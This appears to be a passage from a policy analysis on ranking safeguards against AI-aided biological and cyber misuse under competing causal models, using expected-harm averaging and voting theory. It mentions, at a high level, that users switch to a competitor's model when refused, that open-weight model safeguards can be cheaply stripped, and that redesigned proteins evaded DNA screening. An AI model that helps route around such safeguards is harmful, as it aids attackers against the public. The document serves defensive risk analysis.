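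States pose a different difficulty because a well-resourced programme may not need commercial AI at all. Biopreparat developed biological weapons without it. A modern programme could hire specialists, run AI models that anyone can download, or build its own models. A programme with thousands of staff might gain little uplift even from a very capable AI model.

In one of the September cases, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that served researchers, and the operator regained access within days, which suggests that the researchers valued Claude over the alternatives. But the platform also used a competitor's AI model for requests that Claude would refuse. Users who can switch so easily may prefer one product without depending on it, and vetting by one developer will achieve little if its competitors do not vet users too.

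Even a strict vetting programme could fail against a state. Anthropic believes that a determined, sophisticated state could have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the model, though it does not think that states are currently prioritising this. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) adds that general AI systems may become able to reproduce some of what restricted biological tools do, which would weaken controls on access to those tools. The 70 units that the funder's table gives to safeguard B therefore depend on the assumption that most of the dangerous experts are people whom a developer can turn away. The funder would do better to spend its money on security if the threat is a state that steals AI models.

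### Whether experts benefit first

Another reason to take experts seriously is that AI may help them before it helps novices, because they already have more of the skills that an attack requires. Suppose a project requires a planning step and a practical step. An expert has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at planning and an 80 per cent chance at the practical step, while a novice's chances are 10 and 2 per cent. If AI raises both people's chance at planning to 90 per cent, the expert's overall chance rises by 32 percentage points, from 40 to 72 per cent, and the novice's by 1.6 points, from 0.2 to 1.8 per cent.

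The tests of Mythos 5 fit this pattern. Anthropic found that the AI model gave more help to chemists with more expertise, and that its biological protocols stayed superficial until an expert refined them. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial of novices, AI had no clear effect on whether participants completed the core tasks. If experts benefit first, that result gives little reassurance about experts, and a company that waited for novices to succeed would learn about the danger late.

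However, the invented example does not show that experts account for most of the added risk. The novice's chance of success rose ninefold and the expert's less than twofold. If more than 20 novices tried for every expert, novices would add more successful attacks, although each novice would still almost certainly fail. Even if individual experts benefit first, novices can therefore add more risk in total, unless the experts' attacks are also more harmful.

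Anthropic's own concerns also developed in the opposite order. According to Anthropic, tests clearly put its 2025 models well below the level at which they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, and its safeguards mostly aimed to keep known weapons from novices. It stopped giving that assurance about sophisticated users only with more recent models. This is probably because the two groups had different tasks. Novices would be trying to recreate something known, while experts might try to make something new, which is harder for people and AI alike. Experts probably benefit earlier than novices on the same task, but AI may take longer to become able to help with tasks that only experts would attempt.

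A trial of novices could therefore give a late warning about experts who do the same work, and no warning about experts who attempt something new. To measure how AI affects experts on both kinds of task, researchers would need to randomly assign them to work with or without AI on harmless versions in a real laboratory. The test with ten chemists, three of whom worked without AI, falls well short of that.

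## Whether the two models are really rivals

AI could help both novices and experts, so evidence for one causal model is not necessarily evidence against the other. The models do conflict about the main source of risk, because AI cannot add most of the harm through novices and also add most of it through experts. The funder has to decide whether the two columns of the table describe the same harm in competing ways or describe two separate harms, because the calculation is different in each case.

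### Averaging and adding

If only one pathway is real, either because AI cannot give novices the practical skill they lack or because no capable expert would ever attack, then one column is right and the other is wrong. The funder should then average the columns, weighting each by the probability that it is right. If both pathways are real, and each column gives the harm that a safeguard prevents on its own pathway, the funder should add the columns.

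| Safeguard | Average with equal weights | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| A: classifiers and refusals on general models | 35 | 70 |
| B: vetted access and monitoring for specialists | 40 | 80 |
| C: screening of DNA orders and customers | 42.5 | 85 |

The order is the same because each sum is twice the average. With unequal weights, the two methods can disagree. A funder who sets p at 0.8 gets averages of 50 for A, 22 for B and 44 for C, so A comes first. The sum still favours C because it doesn't depend on p.

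Even when the ranking is the same either way, the funder's risk differs. If only one pathway is real, A will prevent either 60 units or 10, and C either 45 or 40, so a cautious funder has an extra reason to choose C. If both are real, A prevents 70 units and C prevents 85, and the funder doesn't have to guess which column applies.

In their work on cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues had reason both to average and to add. Experts who give different estimates of the same quantity cannot all be right, so the team averages over experts by having each run of the simulation take all its values from one of them, chosen at random with equal chances. The nine types of attack happen alongside one another, so their harms would add up. The team gives no total, explaining that a full one would need many more models.

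Adding the models' estimates also double-counts harm when pathways overlap. One of the nine models covers criminals who steal login details and sell them, and part of its harm comes from ransomware attacks by the buyers. Adding it to a model of all ransomware attacks would count those losses twice. Biological misuse would raise the same problem if an expert used AI to prepare something that a novice then released. That harm involves both kinds of actor but should be counted only once.

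Adding up the harm from both pathways requires knowing the size of each, which can't be worked out from the probability that one is larger. Someone may be 80 per cent sure that novices add more harm than experts, but novices could be adding 51 per cent of the harm or 99 per cent. Suppose the novice pathway is r times as large as the table assumes and the expert pathway is unchanged. A then prevents 60r + 10 units of harm, B prevents 10r + 70, and C prevents 45r + 40. C prevents the most only if r is between about 0.86 and 2. B prevents the most below that range, and A does above it.

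The funder should also check where the columns came from. Two analysts might agree that AI adds 100 units of harm a year and disagree only about who causes it. Adding their columns would imply 200 units, which neither believes. If novices cause a share w of the 100 units, A prevents 60w + 10(1 − w). This has the same form as the formula for an average, with w in place of p, but w is a fact about the world that someone could in principle measure by counting attacks, while p is the funder's confidence in a theory.

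### One larger model

If both pathways may be real, an analyst can put both kinds of actor into one model:

expected harm per year = (N × m × S × D for novices) + (N × m × S × D for experts)

The original dispute is then about how much harm AI adds through each group. Suppose 200 novices each try once a year. Without AI they always fail, and with it they have a 1 per cent chance of success and cause 40 units of harm per success. AI therefore adds 80 units through novices. In the earlier example, AI multiplies the experts' 80 units of harm by k and so adds 80(k − 1) units. The novice-uplift model is correct if k is below 2, and the expert-acceleration model if k is above 2. If AI's only effect on experts is to let them make 24 per cent more attempts, for example, k is 1.24 and AI adds about 19 units through them, compared with 80 through novices.

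Simulation also becomes more informative. Safeguard B came last in every run of the model without experts, but when k varies in the larger model, B does well in some runs and badly in others. It is also clear how to use new evidence, since a trial with novices helps estimate their chance of success and a trial with experts helps estimate k. Murray and colleagues make a related case for publishing detailed numbers, which let experts find exactly where they disagree.

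Righetti's estimate of the risk from lone actors already combines the two models in one equation, adding the risk from PhD biologists to the risk from less trained groups. On its central values, AI adds about seven times as much risk through the less trained groups as through PhD biologists, which favors the novice-uplift model. But the estimate leaves out well-resourced groups and assumes that experts and novices would cause the same harm per success. It therefore excludes much of what the expert-acceleration model claims, and does little to settle the disagreement between the two models.

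Some disputes cannot be turned into disputes about numbers in this way, because they concern how the steps of an attack depend on one another. In their cyber models, Murray and colleagues let techniques combine in three ways. An attacker may need all of them to work, may try all of them and need only one to work, or may have to pick one. Suppose an attacker has two techniques, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, and a safeguard completely blocks one.

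| How the techniques combine | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker needs both | 25% | 0% |
| The attacker tries both and needs one | 75% | 50% |
| The attacker picks one at random | 50% | 25% |

The safeguard removes all of the risk in the first case, a third in the second and half in the third, although the techniques' success rates are the same in all three. Changing those rates cannot turn the first case into the second, because an attacker who needs both techniques always fails when one is blocked.

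The analyst could add a switch to the larger model that selects one of the three arrangements, then assign a probability to each setting. But those probabilities would function as model weights, so the analyst would be averaging over structures again. The larger model also can't account for pathways that nobody has thought to include.

Even a detailed model can miss this kind of dependence. Murray and colleagues treat each step as either a success or a failure, but they point out that in a real attack, a step may partly succeed and leave traces that make a later step harder. A skilled attacker might be better at avoiding these traces or recovering from them. If so, separate success rates for each step would miss some of the differences between experts and novices.

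### Nine models of cyberattacks

The nine cyber models, published in December 2025 by a team led by SaferAI, use one method to cover attackers at every skill level. They use a five-point scale of operational capacity (OC). An OC1 attacker is an amateur with several days and up to $1,000 to spend, while OC5 covers the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

For each type of attack, the team first estimated the four factors assuming that AI gives attackers no real help. It divided the chance of success into steps from a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. It then connected the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each variable depends on the variables that point to it. The network starts from an AI system's scores on two sets of computer security problems. Estimators judged how each factor would change if attackers had a system that could solve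 problems up to a given difficulty, and a simulation combined their answers into expected annual losses in dollars.

The table gives the results for the best AI systems of October 2025.

| Type of attack | Level | Expected losses | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice fraud through phishing | OC1 | Up, by the largest multiple | Among the largest rises in the number of attacks |
| Data theft with bought passwords | OC2 | Up | Many more attacks, but no better chance of success |
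| Theft and sale of login details | OC2 | Up | At least one factor fell |
| Flooding a service with traffic | OC3 | Up | At least one factor fell |
| Ransomware against small firms | OC3 | Up | More attackers and many more successes |
| Ransomware against large firms | OC3 | Down | Slightly more successes |
| Sabotage of small infrastructure | OC4 | Up | Successes rose more than against large sites |
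| Sabotage of large infrastructure | OC4 | Up | Number of attackers rose more than against small sites |
| State espionage | OC5 | Down | All four factors fell |

Murray and colleagues found no consistent pattern by skill level, so they do not treat the results as support for the novice-uplift model, even though the amateurs gained most and the states appeared to lose. In the two ransomware results, attackers of the same skill level gained against small firms and lost against large ones, so the target mattered as well as the attacker's skill.

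The two falls may also come partly from the method. In eight of the nine scenarios, language models stood in for experts. Their responses sometimes included the claim that AI tools would get in a skilled attacker's way, but their ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than the original ones, which alone can lower an average. For quantities such as losses per attack, the team calculates the mean as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. Suppose the original range runs from 0 to 100 with 10 as the most likely value, and the range with AI runs from 5 to 19 with 12 as the most likely value. The mean falls from about 23 to 12, almost half, even though the most likely loss rises by a fifth.

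For ransomware against small firms, the team could compare the language models' estimates with those of nine human experts. Their probabilities differed by less than 6 per cent on average, but the models' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. The experts also expected much larger increases in total risk, in some cases more than ten times what the models estimated. If the models' errors also vary with the type of attacker, they could hide a real pattern or create a false one. The team cannot use the human estimates to check this because they cover only one scenario, at level OC3.

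Murray and colleagues warn against using the exact numbers for decisions, but they think the results can help with relative questions, such as which risks to address first. Ranking safeguards is a relative question, but the models can't yet be used for this because they assume that every attacker has full access to the AI system's dangerous capabilities. Safeguards A and B therefore have no effect in them. The team suggests adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets this access. If that chance were lower for amateurs than for states, classifiers would prevent more harm by the least skilled attackers than by the most skilled, and the ranking of safeguards could depend on skill even if uplift did not.

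### Attackers who change course

All nine models also give each type of attacker a single path, so an attacker who meets a new obstacle doesn't look for another way. Specialists in terrorism risk have argued for years about whether real attackers would. This is a second structural dispute, independent of the one about novices and experts.

In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security completed a risk assessment that ranked 28 biological agents. It used an event tree, a branching diagram of the possible events from the decision to attack to the final harm, with a probability on each branch. Experts assigned probabilities to terrorists' choices as they would for an earthquake or an equipment failure. In *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* (2008), a National Research Council committee objected that the probability of each choice did not depend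 on how much harm it would do. The committee argued that terrorists pick targets and methods that serve their aims, and respond to the defences they see.

Five of the committee's members repeated the criticism in a commentary, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They argue that the same method would have dismissed the attacks of 11 September 2001, because multiplying the small probabilities of that target and that weapon would have given a tiny risk. This example is weaker than it seems, because any single plot is unlikely in advance and a good event tree adds up the risks from a great many plots. The better objection is that the method keeps the probabilities fixed when the defender acts, which is when the funder needs them to change.

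The committee recommended that DHS explore models of intelligent adversaries in addition to event trees, and it described three. One turns the terrorists' random events into decisions that maximise expected damage. Another uses game theory. The third has three stages: the defender invests, the attacker sees the investments and chooses an attack, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever is in place. For a set of defences d, an attack a and a response m, the defender solves

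minimum over d of the maximum over a of the minimum over m of [damage(d, a) − mitigated(d, a, m)]

where "damage" is the expected harm before the response and "mitigated" is the amount that the response prevents. These models calculate the attackers' choices instead of asking experts for their probabilities. DHS replied that it would adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later assessments.

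Merrick and Parnell (2011), in *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, applied both approaches to screening shipping containers for radioactive material. (PRA is probabilistic risk analysis, the family of methods that includes event trees.) They found that the probabilities of an attacker's choices are hard to estimate, especially because the attacker adapts, and that the adaptive methods show explicitly how risk shifts when the defender acts. Their abstract does not report whether the methods led to different choices of defence.

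The two models can rank the same safeguards differently, as an invented example shows. Attackers have two routes, with an expected harm of 100 units on the first and 80 on the second. A narrow safeguard cuts the harm on the first route by 80 per cent and leaves the second unchanged. A broad safeguard cuts the harm on both by 30 per cent. In the fixed model, 60 per cent of attackers take the first route whatever the defender does, and the rest take the second. Expected harm per attacker is then 44 units under the narrow safeguard and 64.4 under the broad one, so the narrow safeguard ranks first. In the adaptive model, every attacker takes whichever route does more harm once the safeguard is in place. Expected harm is then 80 units under the narrow safeguard and 70 under the broad one, which reverses the ranking.

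| Safeguard | Harm left, fixed attackers | Harm left, adaptive attackers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 100 |
| Narrow | 44 | 80 |
| Broad | 64.4 | 70 |

The narrow safeguard is better against fixed attackers and worse against adaptive ones, who move to the second route. If only some attackers adapt, the broad safeguard is better once more than about two thirds do. An analyst could include this dispute in a larger model too, with the share who adapt as a parameter. But someone would first have to build a rule for how attackers choose a route, because changing the fixed probabilities can't make attackers respond to the safeguard.

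Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, side with the National Academies committee because terrorists can research their options before deciding. The committee admitted, however, that its three-stage model is very conservative, because it prepares the defender for the worst possible attack, and defended this as good management. Real attackers may misjudge their options, as Aum Shinrikyo's failures with biological weapons suggest, or may want something other than the greatest possible damage. Some may give up when they see a safeguard, in which case the fixed model underestimates its value. The committee also suggested red teaming, in which people play the attackers, to discover moves that planners have overlooked, though it noted that this does not directly show which defence to buy.

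Experts can probably adapt more easily than novices because they know more ways to do the same work. A novice who depends on one AI system's instructions may have no alternative when it refuses, although another AI system might suggest one. This matters most for safeguard B, because specialists can switch to a competitor's model, as the platform that Anthropic banned did for some requests. If a share x of the dangerous experts responded to vetting by moving to an equally capable system, B would prevent 70(1 − x) units under the expert-acceleration model instead of 70. Once x passed about 43 per cent, B would prevent less than the 40 units that C prevents, assuming that C kept its full effect. C would then be the better choice for the funder even if experts are the main danger.

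## Separate rankings for each model

The simplest way to use the funder's two columns is to keep them separate and report one ranking for each causal model. Here, brackets show the harm that each safeguard removes.

| Rank | Novice-uplift model | Expert-acceleration model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: classifiers and refusals (60) | B: vetted access (70) |
| 2 | C: DNA screening (45) | C: DNA screening (40) |
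| 3 | B: vetted access (10) | A: classifiers and refusals (10) |

The two models rank the safeguards in exactly opposite orders. The analyst can produce this table without a value for p, and a reader who is confident in either model can use that model's column.

Side-by-side rankings can settle some choices. Suppose the funder considers a fourth safeguard that removes 40 units under the novice-uplift model and 30 under the expert-acceleration model, at the same price as the others. C removes more under both models, so the funder can drop the fourth safeguard without deciding which model is right. The funder can't drop any of the original three this way, because each does better than each of the others under one of the models.

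The figures should stay in the table, because a safeguard can lose much of its value without changing its rank. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes research in which protein-design software produced variants of known threats that DNA screening did not reliably catch, a gap the researchers later patched. Such weaknesses matter most under the expert-acceleration model. If they cut C's figure in that column from 40 to 15, C would still rank second.

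### RAND's strategy and its types of attacker

*Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* (RAND, August 2026) matches safeguards to attackers in much the same way. It covers only attacks at least ten times as large as the COVID-19 pandemic and focuses on preventing a release. According to Homeland Security Newswire's article of the same title, the team assessed what different types of actor could do at each step before an attack, then examined where safeguards would hinder them. The six types, according to ScholarPeer, range from an individual or small group with few resources to a state whose AI and life-science research nearly equals that of the United States.

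RAND proposes nine measures that serve four functions between them. The last column of the table gives the attackers for whom each function matters most in RAND's argument.

| Function | Measures | Attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict information and AI tools | Three, including safeguards for open models and managed access to sensitive systems | Individuals with few resources or little expertise |
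| Restrict materials | One: wider screening of products and customers | Individuals with few resources or little expertise |
| Detect misuse | Two: real-time monitoring of AI use, and sharing of warning signs between companies, agencies and governments | Determined actors who can get around restrictions |
| Deter attacks | Three: early warning, attribution and rapid response to outbreaks | Well-funded groups and states |

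Deterrence here means convincing a potential attacker that an attack would be too risky or achieve too little. Attribution, or working out who was responsible, raises the attacker's risk of punishment, and a fast public health response reduces what the attacker can expect to achieve. Detection supports both disruption and deterrence. Someone who spreads questions over several AI models and orders over several suppliers may look harmless to each company, but an organisation that sees all of this activity could recognise the pattern.

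Some attackers are easier to disrupt than to deter. ScholarPeer gives the example of ideologically driven non-state groups, which restrictions may stop but threats of punishment may not. States are the opposite case. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, the strategy's lead author, says safeguards on AI models might stop a lone actor but would not by themselves slow a sophisticated state programme, while early detection and attribution might slow one.

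This supports A's high rank under the novice-uplift model and its low rank under the expert-acceleration model. Guerra's team also tested open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and found them about as capable as the leading AI systems. It also found that many capable actors could cheaply remove their safeguards. A skilled attacker who can do this has little reason to use a model that refuses.

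RAND's analysis is less favourable to B because managed access is a restriction, and RAND expects well-resourced actors to get around restrictions. B can still come first under the expert-acceleration model if the dangerous experts are independent specialists who need a developer's permission. If they work for states, deterrence probably comes first, but the funder's table has no deterrence measure. The funder would therefore need to split the expert column into independent specialists and those who work for states, and add safeguards to the list, since a ranking can't show that the best option is missing.

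All six types of attacker could exist at once, so the harm a safeguard prevents would add up across them. RAND doesn't claim to know which type would exploit AI first, and describes its strategy as robust across a range of possible futures.

RAND recommends layering all nine measures, which is sensible advice for a government but doesn't help a funder choose among them. RAND also warns that several would lose effectiveness if the United States acted alone. ScholarPeer reports that the hardest measures would take more than four years to build, so a funder might start with a slow measure even if a faster one ranks higher today.

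Restricting the analysis to the largest attacks may also affect the order. COVID-19 has killed about 7 million people by the confirmed count, as Guerra notes in a RAND podcast, so RAND's threshold of ten times its scale would mean some 70 million deaths. Righetti's estimate for lone actors counted any epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. Actors who can only recreate known viruses may account for much of the risk above Righetti's threshold but much less of the risk above RAND's. A funder who combined one analysis's novice column with the other's expert column would be comparing different harms.

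Other policy groups separate attackers or scenarios without ranking safeguards. CGSR (2026), a security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reported on a workshop that called for deterrence tailored to particular actors and types of attack. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* distinguishes the risk of general language models helping novices from the risk of specialised biological tools being used to design more harmful pathogens. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, maps safeguards to deliberate misuse and to laboratory accidents. Only some of the safeguards apply to both, so a safeguard that ranks second against misuse alone could rank first for a funder who also cares about accidents.

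### A single list by feasibility and impact

Seven months before the strategy, RAND researchers took a different approach. Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use*, collected proposals from earlier reports, arranged them by the steps in creating a biological threat, and judged each by its likely feasibility and impact. They recommend seven priorities, containing twelve individual measures:

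- removing dangerous information from AI models (five measures)
- classifiers on the inputs and outputs of specialised biological tools
- AI agents that work on biosecurity
- rewards for people who report safety flaws
- enforcement of existing controls on materials and equipment
- better disease surveillance and attribution
- screening of metadata and audit logs before DNA synthesis

The abstract presents this as one set of priorities and mentions no types of attacker. That set is more useful than RAND's later strategy for someone with a limited budget, because it leaves things out. Feasibility also matters, but the funder's table omits it by giving every safeguard the same price and treating all of them as possible to build.

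A single score for impact depends on who the attackers are assumed to be. Removing dangerous information from an AI model has a large impact if the attackers are novices who depend on that information, and a much smaller one if they are experts who already have it. Panellists who score the measure without discussing attackers still assume some mix of them, and two panellists can disagree about the score because they assume different mixes. The resulting ranking therefore gives weights to the causal models without stating them. If the panel scored each measure twice, once for novices and once for experts, readers could tell whether a disagreement was about the measure or about the attackers.

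### Developers' thresholds

AI developers' safety frameworks also distinguish between kinds of uplift. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the associated risks before deploying a model that reaches High. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, regardless of deployment plans.

AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the April 2025 definition of High for biology and chemistry. An AI model reaches this level if it gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create known threats. This is close to the novice-uplift model, but OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice, which would include many of the science graduates in Righetti's middle group and exclude people with no training. OpenAI also compares the AI model with the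 tools available in 2021, before capable chatbots were widespread, so a new model could reach High without helping novices any more than existing AI systems do.

In June 2025, as its models approached High capability in biology, OpenAI announced stronger safeguards, more testing, work with outside experts and additional security controls. A Critical model must be protected during development, when classifiers on a public product are no help because the public cannot use the model. Protection then has to come mainly from security and from controls on the developer's own staff and systems, which are the measures that matter against a state trying to steal the model.

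Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, and CB-2 concerns novel weapons. The company judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2 even though it probably speeds up expert teams, so an AI model can speed up experts to some degree without reaching the threshold.

Anthropic's safeguards are divided the same way. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), the company runs classifiers aimed mainly at novices and also withholds protein design and other research-biology capabilities from general users of its most capable model. These measures resemble A and B. Because a developer can adopt both, Anthropic doesn't have to rank them, but it still has to decide how much effort to put into each.

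For cyber misuse, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* combines both causal models in one definition, which covers AI that significantly lowers the barriers to entry for malicious actors or significantly increases the impact of their operations. The definition can therefore trigger safeguards under either model, but it doesn't specify which safeguards should come first.

These definitions may soon change, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

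### Combining ranks without magnitudes

A funder who wants one ranking but distrusts the figures could combine only the rank positions. Analysts often trust an order more than the numbers behind it, as Murray and colleagues do with their cyber models. One method is to add up each safeguard's ranks and choose the lowest total. A gets 1 + 3, B gets 3 + 1 and C gets 2 + 2, so all three tie at 4. Every safeguard ties whenever two rankings are exact opposites. With n safeguards, a safeguard in position i in the first ranking is in position n + 1 − i in the second, so its total is always n + 1.

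The tie can easily break for a bad reason. Suppose someone adds a slightly worse copy of A that removes 59 units under the novice-uplift model and 9 under the expert-acceleration model. Nobody would buy the copy, because A costs the same and does better under both models. But the copy ranks between A and C under the novice-uplift model and below A under the expert-acceleration model. B and C therefore drop one place under the novice-uplift model, while A keeps its place in both rankings and now wins. A slightly worse copy of B would make B win in the same way, and a slightly worse copy of C would make C win.

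| Option added to the list | A's total | B's total | C's total | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| Slightly worse A | 4 | 5 | 5 | A |
| Slightly worse B | 5 | 4 | 5 | B |
| Slightly worse C | 5 | 5 | 4 | C |

Whoever writes the list can therefore choose the winner. The choice of options could also determine the winner by accident, because real lists contain similar options. For example, the list by Dettman and colleagues includes five ways of removing information, which could affect a rank sum very differently if an analyst entered them separately instead of as one strategy.

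Majority comparison avoids this problem by comparing safeguards two at a time and placing higher the one that ranks higher under most models. The funder's two models disagree about every pair, so every comparison is a tie. Adding a third model breaks all the ties, but the majority ranking then matches the third model's ranking, even if the funder thinks that model has a 1 per cent chance of being right.

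Three models can also produce a circle. Suppose a different set of models gives these rankings:

| Model | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

A beats B under models 1 and 3, B beats C under models 1 and 2, and C beats A under models 2 and 3. Each safeguard loses to another under two of the three models, so none beats both of the others. If a committee compares two safeguards and then compares the winner with the third, the order of the comparisons decides the result. C wins if the committee starts with A and B, A wins if it starts with B and C, and B wins if it starts with A and C. Adding each safeguard's ranks across the models gives a three-way tie at 6.

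The Marquis de Condorcet described such circles in the eighteenth century as a problem for elections. Around 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty goes beyond majority voting. Treat each causal model as a voter. Arrow's theorem concerns rules that take any set of rankings and return one complete, consistent ranking. If there are at least two voters and at least three options, no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

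- If every model ranks one safeguard above another, the combined ranking does too.
- The combined order of two safeguards depends only on how the models order those two.
- No single model determines the combined ranking whatever the others say.

Rank sums violate the condition about pairs, because adding a copy of A changed the order of A and B. Majority comparison satisfies the three conditions but sometimes produces a circle instead of a ranking. Using one model's ranking and ignoring the rest is consistent but makes that model a dictator.

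There are two ways to avoid the theorem's result. One is to show that the troublesome sets of rankings won't occur. Suppose the safeguards fall on a line from those that work best against novices to those that work best against experts, in the order A, C, B. If every model ranks one point on the line highest, and ranks safeguards lower the further they are from it in either direction, C can never come last. An odd number of such models cannot produce a majority circle. The funder's two models fit this pattern. A wider list might not, because deterrence by attribution and rapid response depends on attackers' fear of the consequences as well as their skill.

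The other way to avoid Arrow's result is to use the magnitudes. The theorem applies to rules that use only the order of the options. That limit makes sense in elections, because there is no agreed unit for comparing voters' satisfaction. The funder can use harm prevented per year as the unit, provided that both models measure the same harm. In a ranking, A's lead of 15 units over C under the novice-uplift model and its deficit of 30 units under the expert-acceleration model count as equal and opposite. If the figures are even roughly right, the funder has no reason to ignore the difference in size.

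### Choosing from rankings that disagree

Separate rankings are most useful when several parties have to make decisions. A government, a developer and a charity may disagree about who the dangerous actors are, but each can use the same table without accepting the others' weights. Separate rankings also show which disputes are worth resolving. If a new study raised B's figure under the expert-acceleration model from 70 to 90, neither ranking would change, but evidence about which model is right could change the choice.

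The main objection is that the funder still has to choose a safeguard to fund. Two opposite rankings justify any of the three, because A and B each come first once and C never comes last. A decision-maker can therefore choose on other grounds and then cite whichever ranking supports the choice. For example, a company that earns money from specialist users could accurately cite the novice-uplift model, which ranks vetting them last, and a company that releases open-weight models could just as accurately cite the expert-acceleration model, which ranks classifiers and refusals last.

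A single list doesn't prevent this, because whoever compiles it can make the same choice when scoring impact, and outsiders are less likely to notice it there. With separate rankings, a critic can at least ask why the company relied on one column. The answer will be more credible if the company named its preferred model, or its rule for choosing between models, before it saw the rankings. Such a rule could weight the models, or limit the worst result or the greatest regret across them. Without a rule, a funder who buys A is acting as if novices were the main danger, even if no one has argued for that view.

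## Bayesian model averaging of safeguard effects

Bayesian model averaging turns the funder's two columns into one ranking and takes account of the size of each effect. The formula is:

averaged effect of safeguard a = P(M₁) × e(a, M₁) + P(M₂) × e(a, M₂) + … + P(Mₖ) × e(a, Mₖ)

Here P(Mᵢ) is the probability of model i, e(a, Mᵢ) is the harm that safeguard a prevents if model i is right, and the probabilities add up to 1. The funder buys the safeguard with the highest average. A safeguard's average does not depend on the other safeguards, so adding a slightly worse copy of A, which changed the winner under rank sums, does not change it here.

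Statisticians developed Bayesian model averaging to make predictions. In *A Research Agenda for Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (1987), Draper, Hodges and colleagues proposed research on how to carry uncertainty about models through to final decisions. Draper's 1995 paper, which discusses the oil forecasts, gives the formula as an average of the predictions from each model structure, weighted by the probability of that structure given the data. The idea was older, but advances in computing had only recently made it practical. In the tutorial *Bayesian model averaging* (1999), Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues also warn, as Draper does, against relying on a single model.

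### Threshold weights

With weight p on the novice-uplift model and 1 − p on the expert-acceleration model, the averages for the three safeguards are:

- A (classifiers and refusals): 60p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 50p
- B (vetted access): 10p + 70(1 − p) = 70 − 60p
- C (DNA screening): 45p + 40(1 − p) = 40 + 5p

| p | A | B | C | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 58 | 41 | B |
| 0.4 | 30 | 46 | 42 | B |
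| 0.5 | 35 | 40 | 42.5 | C |
| 0.6 | 40 | 34 | 43 | C |
| 0.8 | 50 | 22 | 44 | A |

B has the highest average when p is below about 0.46, C when p is between about 0.46 and 0.67, and A when p is above about 0.67. These two values of p are the threshold weights. If one safeguard prevents g more units than another under the novice-uplift model and h fewer under the expert-acceleration model, it has the higher average when p is above h / (g + h). A prevents 15 more units than C under the novice-uplift model and 30 fewer under the expert-acceleration model, so A has the higher average when p is above 30/45, or about 0.67. C prevents 35 more units than B under the first model and 30 fewer under the second, so C has the higher average when p is above 30/65, or about 0.46.

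The funder therefore doesn't need an exact value of p. Two advisers who put p at 0.5 and 0.65 can both recommend C, and anyone sure that it lies between 0.7 and 0.9 can recommend A. A wrong choice also loses little when p is close to a threshold. Buying B instead of C loses 2.5 units on average at p = 0.5, while buying C instead of B loses 17 at p = 0.2.

C can prevent the most on average even though it isn't the best safeguard under either model. A funder who knew which model was right would never choose C, but the funder has to choose before finding out. If experts turn out to be the danger, A prevents 60 units less than B, and C prevents only 30 less. If novices are the danger, B prevents 50 units less than A, and C prevents only 15 less. At p = 0.6, A has a 60 per cent chance of being the best safeguard, but it prevents 40 units on average and C prevents 43.

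A safeguard that comes second under both models leads at some value of p only if its average is higher than that of A and B at the weight where they tie. That weight is 6/11, or about 0.55, where A and B each average 37.3 units and C averages 42.7. The fourth safeguard from the previous section, which prevents 40 units under one model and 30 under the other, averages 35.5 there, so it would never lead even if C were unavailable. C would also stop leading if redesigned proteins cut its figure under the expert-acceleration model to 15. It would then average 31.4 at the tie, and the funder should buy B below 0.55 and A above.

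An average doesn't show how far the models disagree. Draper splits the variance of an averaged prediction into the average variance within each model and the variance between the models' central predictions. Suppose p is 0.5 and every figure in the funder's table could be up to 50 per cent too high or too low, with all values in that range equally likely. About 80 per cent of the variance in A's effect then comes from the disagreement between the models, compared with 4 per cent for C. More precise numbers within each model would do little to reduce the uncertainty about A's effect. Draper recommends reporting each model's result and probability alongside the average, so that readers can judge whether the combined answer is sensible.

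### The premises behind the average

The argument for buying the safeguard with the highest average has four premises:

1. The causal models exclude one another, and one of them is right.
2. The funder can give each model a probability.
3. The models measure harm on the same scale.
4. The funder should minimise expected harm.

If all four premises hold, the averaged effect is the expected amount of harm a safeguard prevents, and the conclusion follows by arithmetic. Each premise is open to challenge.

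Link and Barker (2006), in an overview of the method for ecologists, state the assumption that one of the models is true, meaning that it generated the data. This assumption fails for the funder's models if both pathways are real, because the funder should then add the two columns. The analyst can fix this by listing four possibilities: only the novice pathway is real, only the expert pathway is real, both are, or neither is. Let u be the total probability of the possibilities in which the novice pathway is real, and let v be the total for the expert pathway. If the harms don't overlap, A's average is 60u + 10v, and the averages for B and C follow the same pattern.

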